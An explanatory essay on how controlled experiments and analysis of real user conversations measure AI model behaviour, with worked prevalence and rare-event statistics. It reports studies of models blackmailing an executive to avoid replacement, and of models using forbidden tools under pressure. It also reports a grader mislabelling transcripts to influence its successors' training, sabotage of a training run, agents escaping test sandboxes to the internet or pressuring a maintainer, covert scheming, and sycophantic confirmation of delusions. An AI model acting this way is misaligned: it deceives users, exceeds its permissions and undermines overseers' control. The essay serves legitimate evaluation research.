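# Controlled experiments and the analysis of real conversations as ways to study how AI models behave

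## What the two methods measure

Consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text in reply. Researchers have two main ways to study how a model behaves, for instance how often it flatters people or breaks its operator's rules. They can run a controlled experiment, in which they put the model into situations they designed and compare the results, or they can study conversations that ordinary users have already had with it. The two methods often produce different figures for what sounds like the same behaviour, and sometimes both figures are right because the methods measured different quantities.

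### What goes into a model and what comes out

The *context* of a reply is everything that goes into the model before it writes that reply, which is usually more than the user's question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes this input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, and developer messages come from whoever made the application, such as a shop's customer-service bot. The list also includes the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, and the output of tools, which are programs, such as a web browser, that the model can use during a task. Users typically see only some of this. In a very long ChatGPT conversation, the software also cuts some material so the rest fits, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

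The program splits the context into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called "temperature" controls how it picks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, explains that at zero the program always picks the most likely token. Higher settings make the choice partly random, so a model can refuse on one run and comply on the next, given the same context. What it does in a context is therefore best described by a probability, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the *elicitation probability* of a query. The direct way to estimate it is to send the query many times and calculate the fraction of replies that show the behaviour. Many of the queries in that paper had probabilities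 above zero but below 1%, so a single try would usually miss the behaviour.

The probability of a model behaving in a given way varies with context, sometimes because of details irrelevant to the question. Lin describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg gave models moral dilemmas and found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful request without changing its meaning could also change the chance of a harmful reply. An estimate for one query was therefore a poor guide to the model's overall behaviour, but estimates over many queries gave good predictions for new ones.

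Psychologists have argued for decades over a human version of this problem. Situationists hold that people's moral conduct depends heavily on incidental circumstances, such as a pleasant smell or the noise of a lawnmower, and that character traits explain less than most people suppose. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) points out that many moral tests for language models assume instead that a model has stable values to measure. It is no safer to assume that a model has a stable personality. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models given identical personality instructions expressed that personality quite differently from one setting to another, and less consistently in open-ended conversation than in structured tasks.

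### Setting the context, or taking it as it comes

In a controlled experiment, the researcher sets the context, or assigns people to conditions at random, and compares the outcomes. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools that were each supposed to complete it. One tool was safe, and the instructions forbade the other and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error message that made clear the model had done nothing wrong. The model then received increasingly urgent messages about, for example, a deadline or a shortage of resources. The researchers wrote 979 scenarios, ran each under six kinds of pressure, and recorded whether the model used the forbidden tool.

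All four highlighted models chose the harmful tools more often under high pressure than under none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure. In another comparison, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tools had harmless-sounding names. The tools' functions and the warnings stayed the same, so the names must account for the rise.

Experiments are good for this kind of inference. But the 79.0% rate applies to situations where Gemini's safe option never works and its superiors keep pressing it. The experiment doesn't measure how common those situations are, so the rate doesn't estimate how often Gemini misbehaves in real workplaces.

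In an observational study, researchers analyse conversations that took place anyway, without assigning any conditions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Language models, called *graders* in this role, labelled the conversations, and Clio, a privacy-preserving tool, summarised the patterns. The most common severe problem, in which the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. They estimated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

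### Prevalence

A single formula connects the two kinds of study. *Prevalence* is the share of conversations, or of users, in which a behaviour occurs. For conversations:

prevalence = Σ (share of traffic with that context) × (probability of the behaviour in that context)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all contexts that occur. Traffic means the conversations in a model's *deployment*, its use by ordinary users after release. An experiment estimates the second factor for contexts the researcher chose, while an observational study estimates the total for the traffic that occurred.

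Suppose a behaviour appears in 40% of high-pressure contexts and in 1% of ordinary ones.

| High-pressure share of traffic | Contribution of high-pressure contexts | Contribution of ordinary contexts | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 × 40% = 0.80% | 0.98 × 1% = 0.98% | 1.78% |
| 20% | 0.20 × 40% = 8.00% | 0.80 × 1% = 0.80% | 8.80% |

Prevalence is almost five times higher in the second row, although the model is the same. An experimenter would report 40% and 1% for both rows and could not tell them apart. Someone who knew only the total prevalence could not tell how the behaviour varied across contexts. A prevalence of 1.78% could come from the model in the first row, where high-pressure contexts are 2% of traffic and produce 45% of the cases, or from a model that shows the behaviour 1.78% of the time in every context. A developer would want to fix those two models differently.

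Real traffic has the same structure. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for the harms they were studying in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development. Software made up roughly 40% of use, so it added at most about 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Relationship and lifestyle conversations would add as much with only 5% of the traffic. If software use fell by half and other use stayed the same, the overall rate would rise even if Claude hadn't changed.

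Sorting conversations by topic in this way gives an observational study some evidence about the second factor, but it is weaker than an experiment's because nobody assigned the topics. People who ask about a failing relationship may also be more distressed than people who ask about a bug, or may talk for longer, and the 8% reflects any such differences as well as the topic.

The formula simplifies what it describes in two ways. Long conversations almost never share an identical context, so researchers have to group contexts into categories such as "high-pressure", and the probability for each group is an average over its members. The experimenter's 40% can be used in the formula only if the high-pressure contexts in the laboratory resemble, on average, the ones that users bring. The two factors also affect each other, because a model's early replies become part of the later context. Sharma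 and colleagues found that most of the patterns of distorted belief they examined got worse as the conversation went on. A model that questions a strange idea at the start may rarely reach the contexts in which a more agreeable model does worst.

Counting users instead of conversations changes the figure again. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of several queries produces a behaviour as one minus the product of the chances that each query does not. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations and conversations are independent, a person who has a hundred of them has about a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once.

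### Where the estimates can mislead

*Ecological validity* is how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in ordinary use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the content of the input, the task, and the environment of the exchange, and tests the last of these. The researchers sent identical prompts to seven systems through the ordinary chat interface and through the API, the direct connection that software developers and most researchers use. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Some of the gap may come from providers running slightly different models behind the two routes, which the researchers could not check. Even if so, the gap still matters to someone using API results to predict what chat users will see.

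*Confounding* occurs when a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Sharma and colleagues also looked at a year of conversations that users had submitted with feedback, and found that worrying exchanges became more common, particularly after May 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models could have caused the increase, but so could a change in who was sending feedback or in how much people trusted the assistant, and the researchers do not attribute it to any model version. Carelessly designed experiments can also be confounded. Lin describes a study of cultural differences that prompted simulated Chinese subjects in Chinese and simulated Americans in English, so either culture or language could have caused the differences it found.

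A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises when the conversations studied differ systematically from those left out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from the API and from the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. They say their rates best represent this filtered slice. A larger sample drawn in the same way would still lack the excluded conversations.

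### Three positions

One view is that experiments should come first, because only an experimenter can change one thing and hold the rest constant, and because some of the contexts that matter most are too rare or too new to appear in past traffic. Sehwag and colleagues reason that developers have trained current models so heavily for safety that they will seldom choose a harmful option in a neutral setting, so a tester has to apply pressure to see the weakness. On this view, it is acceptable not to know what share of real traffic a tested context makes up, because catastrophic behavior in even one context in a million is worth knowing about before anyone has counted the contexts.

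Others would start from real conversations, because what happens to the public depends on the total and because users bring contexts that a researcher would be unlikely to invent. Sharma and colleagues found people who had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. A test made up of short, single questions would contain nothing like this. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, similarly criticize the usual tests before a release because many of the prompts are chosen for being likely to cause failures, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often failures will happen.

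The third position is to combine the methods. Some designs compare conversations before and after a model release, or randomly assign users to different versions of a product. Williams and colleagues take the openings of past conversations and have a new model write the next reply, a technique called replay. In their notation, *D* with the subscript *Y* is the distribution of contexts that arose while model *Y* was in use, and *r*(*X* → *Y*) is the rate at which a new model *X* misbehaves when it answers them. The first factor of the formula comes from real traffic and the second from a controlled run of the new model. Williams and colleagues would keep the traditional stress tests for rare and severe failures, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* also presents replay as a "complementary signal" alongside targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate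 attempts to provoke failures). Replay's forecasts still depend on users having roughly the same kinds of conversations with the new model as they had with the old one.

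## The case for controlled experiments

The case for putting experiments first rests on how well they identify causes and on how rare some of the most feared behaviour is.

### Finding causes

Statisticians define the effect of something by comparing two versions of the same case. Take one feature of a context, such as a warning that the model will soon be shut down. Let *Y*(1) be the outcome if the context includes the feature and *Y*(0) the outcome if it doesn't, scored 1 when the reply shows the behaviour and 0 when it does not. The average effect of the feature is

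E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the cases under study.

We can normally observe only one of a case's two possible outcomes, since a patient either takes the drug or doesn't. An observational study therefore has to compare different cases, which leaves it open to confounding. Medical trials deal with this by assigning patients at random, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they get the drug.

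A language model allows a closer comparison than a person does, because it starts every run from the same state, whereas a person would remember the earlier rounds. The researcher can send the same context with and without the feature, a hundred times each, keeping everything else identical. The share of replies that show the behaviour with the feature, minus the share without it, estimates the feature's effect in that context. Averaging these differences over many contexts estimates the average effect, E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].

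In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) changed a single sentence in a grading prompt. They asked models to label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". In one version of the prompt, the grader read that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such refusals. In another version, it read that they would use transcripts labelled "compliant" for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the wrong label in 74.4% of its calls under the first version and 3.3% under the second. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the sentence must account for the gap of 71 percentage points. In ordinary records of grading work, prompts that mention training would probably differ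 from other prompts in several ways at once, which would make it harder to attribute a gap to any one difference.

The size of an effect depends on the baseline. Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled 85.6% of calls with the first version of the sentence, 16.7% with the reversed version and 27.8% with the sentence removed. The effect of the first version is therefore 69 percentage points compared with the reversed version and 58 compared with no sentence.

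An experiment can also correctly identify a cause in the materials it tested and still mislead about other materials. Lin distinguishes *internal validity*, whether the manipulation produced the change, from *external validity*, whether the same relationship holds elsewhere. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important, so the 71-point figure may not hold for grading in general. Changing one word may also change more than the researcher intended. Lin cites work in which extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Careful experimenters therefore word each condition in many different ways and check that the effect persists.

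### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose each conversation independently has a probability *p* of containing a failure. The chance that *n* conversations contain no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If *n* conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

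If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A researcher who finds none can conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. Yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures every day. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the researcher would need to examine about 30 million conversations, even if the grader never missed a case.

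Rare behavior is also hard to find in tests. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found three in which it had reached the open internet from inside the test environment. That is about one run in 47,000. A review of 10,000 runs would have had an 81% chance of finding none. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reported that the company later found a fourth case, after finding a batch of transcripts that its first review had missed.

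Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test without failures provides. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error takes 299 prompts, which is easy to run. At lower failure rates, a test without failures soon provides almost no evidence. For example, if a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, 520 prompts without a failure reduce the odds that the rate is 0.1% by only 23%.

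Kaur proposes using a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a procedure draws a harmful reply from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time, a single clean run provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. This is the best argument for deliberately placing models in unusual situations. But if a situation makes every model fail at the same rate, the result provides no evidence about whether a particular model is safe.

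### The blackmail experiments

The best-known experiments of this sort are in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which the company published in 2025. Each model played an email agent at a fictional firm and could read staff messages and send its own. In the main scenario it came across emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Nobody told it to threaten him. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers, 100 times in each condition. They varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the goal in its instructions, such as serving American interests, conflicted with the firm's new direction. The rates of blackmail for five of the models were:

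| Model | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

Blackmail disappeared when the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, so they concluded that these had caused it. The causes also differed between models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it had a conflicting goal, while Claude Opus 4 did so almost as often without one. By the rule of three, the zeros in the last column are still compatible with a rate of up to 3%, since each comes from 100 runs. A 3% rate across ordinary office work would mean an enormous number of incidents.

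Some models wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical, which sounds like a motive. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this kind of explanation by rerunning models from points partway through their reasoning. In four models, statements about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove and had almost no effect on the final decision to blackmail. The threat of replacement in the emails made a large difference, but the model's written remarks about its survival apparently did not.

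Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. Its researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and had removed harmless alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. They also placed the affair and the replacement close together in a short set of emails, which may have prompted the models to use everything they were given. The company said it knew of no such behaviour in any real deployment and did not expect these scenarios to be common. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, written when GPT-5 was current, likewise described significantly harmful scheming as a future risk, not something its deployed models were about to do.

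### Comparable behaviour in real use

Probably the closest real case so far occurred in February 2026, when a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, and the agent published an article attacking him personally. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's summary, in which he describes the episode as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. A reader objected that, without seeing the agent's prompt, nobody can tell whether it acted on its own. Lynch and colleagues accept that it did and call the case a real-world warning sign. As in the blackmail test, an agent used a person's reputation against him when he stood in its way, though this agent attacked him publicly rather than threatening him in private.

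There is much more evidence of less dramatic misbehaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with those of users or developers, and related behaviour includes ignoring direct instructions, lying to users and getting round safeguards. None of the incidents was catastrophic. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a monitoring project with British government funding, counted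 over 300 real-world incidents in July 2026, nearly twice the number in June.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the independent evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR took 24 of the cases from public documents and believes most of those happened in real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and engaged in some deception. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

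Testing and real use have also become harder to tell apart. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a cybersecurity exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, in which agents had live internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they acted outside the scope of the test. One agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, invented online identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. OpenAI replied that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. That is fair, because the institute had switched off the developers' safety filters. But the target was a real person, and in some runs agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

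Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that, by September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour from internal tests and the real world. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, some meant to provoke failures, so even a low failure rate can produce a total that large. The total therefore doesn't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. The 698 incidents on X don't show this either, because people tend to post surprising conversations rather than typical ones.

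The statements from 2025 are out of date about misbehaviour by agents in general, which is now well documented. There is still little public evidence of anything like blackmail in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing blackmail on the original tests.

### Possibility and frequency

Critics object that a contrived scenario shows only what *can* happen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list several versions of this objection: researchers may design the scenario in ways that encourage unethical behaviour, the model may be playing a role that the prompt suggests, and a successful demonstration may show that the model can do something without showing that it tends to. They add that such experiments don't establish how common the behaviour is.

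Experimenters mostly accept the last point but say they had a different aim. Car makers, similarly, don't run crash tests to estimate how often drivers hit walls. Kaur puts the argument mathematically. Suppose a test procedure has a 1% chance of reporting a failure that the model cannot produce. One reproduced failure then multiplies by 100 the odds that the model is capable of it. For a rare failure, finding no failure leaves those odds almost unchanged, however many prompts the tester used. Experimenters can also test a remedy before anyone is hurt. When Anthropic added direct instructions against, among other things, using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, a large but clearly insufficient improvement.

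The reply is sound, but it limits what an experimenter may claim. A possible failure matters only if something like its context could arise in practice, and showing that it could requires a separate argument about how people use the model. For each of their findings, Lynch and colleagues ask whether such a context could arise and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

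Scenarios built to find failures are also a poor way to rank models. In one such scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 attempts, while ten other models did so in none of their 200 attempts. The researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, and a different version might have led another model to sabotage the run. Each of the other models had only 20 attempts, and zero sabotage in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

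### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Some methods use a manageable test to try to estimate how often a behavior occurs. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query in a test set elicits the behavior, then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the set gets larger.

Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred fails with a probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand with a probability of one in 10,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 9.2, so the figure shrinks by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further factor of ten, to 6.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer could thus predict that a typical 100,000 queries would include one that fails about once in 60 tries,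 without having found that query.

The researchers give each query a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its elicitation probability. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. They then set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for ψ to forecast the score of the worst of *n* queries. They use a straight line because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts this shape for the upper tail of many distributions.

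When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests on the single worst query, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. The method fits its forecast to ten data points, so an unlucky test set can skew the result. The researchers also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test set, and they drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same artificial source. The forecast may not hold if real users ask different things or change their approach when one fails.

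Another method is stratified sampling, in which the researcher divides traffic into groups, or strata, samples the risky ones far more heavily than their size would justify, and then weights each stratum's failure rate by its true share of traffic. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only where an agent has access to private email and learns that it will be replaced, and that such contexts make up one conversation in 10,000. The failure rate within them is then one in 1,000, so 20,000 of these conversations would contain about 20 failures. Multiplying the observed rate by the stratum's share gives the overall rate of one in 10 million. A simple random sample would need 200 million conversations to contain as many failures.

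Jones and colleagues suggest a related technique, *importance sampling*, for the replies to a single query. The researcher makes harmful-looking replies come up more often than they naturally would, then gives each one proportionally less weight in the estimate.

Stratified sampling saves work only if the researcher knows where the failures are. If the researcher also checks a million conversations from the rest of the traffic and finds no failures, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 3 failures per million there, which is 30 times the overall estimate. Experiments can help the researcher choose the strata by showing which features of a context cause the behaviour, but the weights still have to come from real traffic.

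## The case for studying real conversations

Besides supplying those weights, real conversations expose failures that nobody thought to test for, and they show what the user did to bring a failure about.

### Failures nobody thought to test for

A tester has to imagine a failure before writing a test for it. Williams and colleagues warn that tests may not cover the uses that would make a new model misbehave, so developers may learn of a failure only after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find such failures in ChatGPT's traffic. Language models, given no specific kinds of failure to look for, searched past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then judged whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain it. Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach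 of OpenAI's Model Spec.

In one of these conversations, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but worded the request ambiguously. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without checking what the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code, lost everything in the sheet, and complained. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to do the next step instead of doing it. Any one of those messages would probably pass a test of single replies.

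OpenAI's models started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the habit "crept in subtly", unlike bugs that show up as a bad test score. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company measured the habit only after a safety researcher asked for the two words to be added to an investigation of ChatGPT's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The counts didn't explain the habit, but OpenAI traced it partly to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors.

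Sheahan's method starts with unhappy users, so it will tend to miss failures that users enjoy. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to count some of these failures.

### Three kinds of distortion

Anthropic's summary illustrates the problems the study looked for with the example of a user who is having trouble in a relationship and asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude simply agrees, the user may come to believe something false, which the researchers call *reality distortion*. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may displace the user's actual values (*value judgment distortion*). If Claude drafts an angry message that the user sends unchanged, the user may have done something they wouldn't otherwise have done (*action distortion*).

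The researchers rated each conversation none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion. For reality distortion, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe. For action distortion, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe. The researchers also rated four *amplifying factors*, which they expected to make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis.

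The analysis had four stages:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened 1,499,397 conversations. It discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened.
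3. Opus wrote short descriptions of what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

When the researchers compared Opus's ratings with a person's on a small test set, over 95% were within one level. The approximate rates in the full sample, as Anthropic's summary gives them, were:

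| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues report a severe rate of 0.076% for reality distortion, or about 1 in 1,300. Action distortion has the highest moderate rate but the lowest severe rate, so which problem looks most common depends on the cut-off. Its low severe rate may be partly due to how severity is defined, because few single conversations would show a person handing over decisions across several areas of life.

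By topic, roughly 5% of conversations on health had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, between the 8% for relationships and lifestyle and the under 1% for software development. (A chart in Anthropic's summary puts the relationships figure nearer 9.5%.)

### The user's part

In one group of severe cases, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were watching them. They asked questions like "am I crazy?", and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. The users then built on each answer, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. This sort of flattering agreement was the most common mechanism across all the reality distortion cases, and outright fabrication was rare. Users who asked for moral verdicts or ready-made messages also seldom pushed back, but their conversations tended not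 to escalate.

Anthropic concludes that users mostly gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along with it. A test with a scripted user could reproduce such a conversation only if its author already knew that people behave this way. The finding also affects how to fix the problem. A developer who thought the problem was Claude pushing its opinions on people would train it to be less assertive, which might do little for users who keep asking until they get a verdict.

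### Why the study measures potential

Sharma and colleagues define distortion in terms of the user's own values and the facts of their situation, and a transcript often contains neither. Suppose two people ask Claude to write a message ending a relationship, and both send it. One has wanted to leave for months, and the message reflects what she wants. The other was angry for an evening and regrets sending it the next day. Their transcripts could be identical. The researchers therefore rated conversations for *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether they were of a kind that could lead to distortion.

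Users' later decisions are just as hard to see. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations in which people sought help with buying something, mostly hotel rooms. The assistant suggested options or places to buy in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and no user reported having made the purchase or given up on it. The sample is small and comes from a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, and a single AI assistant did the labelling. Still, the result is unsurprising, because people who have received advice have little reason to report back on what they did.

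Sharma and colleagues found conversations with signs of actual distortion. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, saying things like "you've opened my eyes", and some had gone on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it, often after sending a message it had drafted. The researchers think these figures are probably lower bounds. A user who regrets a message may never tell Claude, and a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy won't describe the belief as a mistake.

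### Users' approval

The researchers also analysed 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it had a higher share of positive ratings. The share was below average in conversations with signs of actual action or value judgment distortion, which often included regret, but above average in those where users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

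This is worrying for a developer who trains models on user ratings, but it doesn't show that users liked the distortion itself. The pattern held across topics, so the mix of topics probably doesn't explain it. But people who trust the assistant more may be more likely to ask it for verdicts and also rate it more generously. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

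A separate laboratory test addressed part of this gap by comparing different replies to the same prompt. It used a *preference model*, a program that developers train to predict which replies people will prefer and then use to train assistants. The researchers generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a grader marked the disempowering ones. The researchers then used the preference model to select the top-rated reply from larger and larger sets. The share of disempowering replies among those selected should have risen with the size of the set if the model favoured them, or fallen if it disfavoured them, but it changed little.

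The preference model didn't show the strong preference that the thumbs data seemed to show, but training with it wouldn't have removed the behaviour either. The test doesn't measure how often such choices arise, since the researchers selected the prompts for being difficult. Its result also depends on what counts as disempowering. In one example, a tired user with a report due, who hadn't eaten by early afternoon, asked the assistant to "just decide for me". The preference model gave a score of 0.838 to a reply that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grader counted the first reply as disempowering, but many people in that position would welcome it.

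### The missing counterfactual

The most serious objection to drawing conclusions about harm from transcripts is that they don't show what would have happened otherwise. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) defines the effect of a single message in the usual way, as the average difference between people's outcomes after that message and their outcomes if the chatbot had sent another one at the same point. A transcript sometimes contains a hint of the outcome after the message that was sent, but never of the outcome after the alternative.

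Suppose an assistant confirms the delusions of 1,000 users, and 300 of them act on what they believe. If 250 of those 300 would have acted even if the assistant had challenged them, a developer who eliminated the confirmations would prevent only the other 50 cases. A researcher couldn't tell from the transcripts whether that number was 5, 50 or 295.

Correlations within the data don't establish what causes what. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion generally rose with the user's apparent vulnerability. Distressed people may ask for more reassurance, or a chatbot that confirms their fears may make them more distressed. Some of the correlation may also come from the labels, because the same grader rated vulnerability and distortion from the same text, and a long, emotional conversation gives the grader more opportunities to find each. The definitions of dependence and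 action distortion also overlap, so a user who takes every decision to Claude will score highly on both.

The order of events provides somewhat better evidence. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Psychiatrists have long known that television and radio can shape the content of delusions without causing them, and chatbots might do the same. The researchers therefore compared two statistical models of the messages, one in which users and chatbots influenced each other's later messages and one in which only users influenced chatbots. The two-way model fitted far better, with a test statistic of 2,988 where about 8 would have been significant. Users' delusional messages had a stronger immediate association with what chatbots wrote next than the reverse, but the association from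 chatbot to user lasted longer.

Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than an experiment, which they say would be unethical. Their model accounts for what the user had already written, but not for anything the messages leave out. For example, if a user was becoming manic over several days, the illness could produce more and more delusional messages while the chatbot echoed them. The chatbot's messages would then help predict the user's later ones without having caused them. Most participants also came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the results may not apply to other users.

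### What doesn't require a causal estimate

Much of the case for studying real conversations holds despite this objection. If Claude confirms a delusion in one conversation in 1,300, that is how Claude behaves, whether or not the user would have believed the delusion anyway. Anthropic can reasonably want to stop it for that reason alone, just as a hospital would want to stop its doctors giving bad advice even to patients who ignore it. An accurate count does need accurate labels, and a reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage* suspected that false positives alone could produce a rate this low. But better labelling could fix that without any experiment on users.

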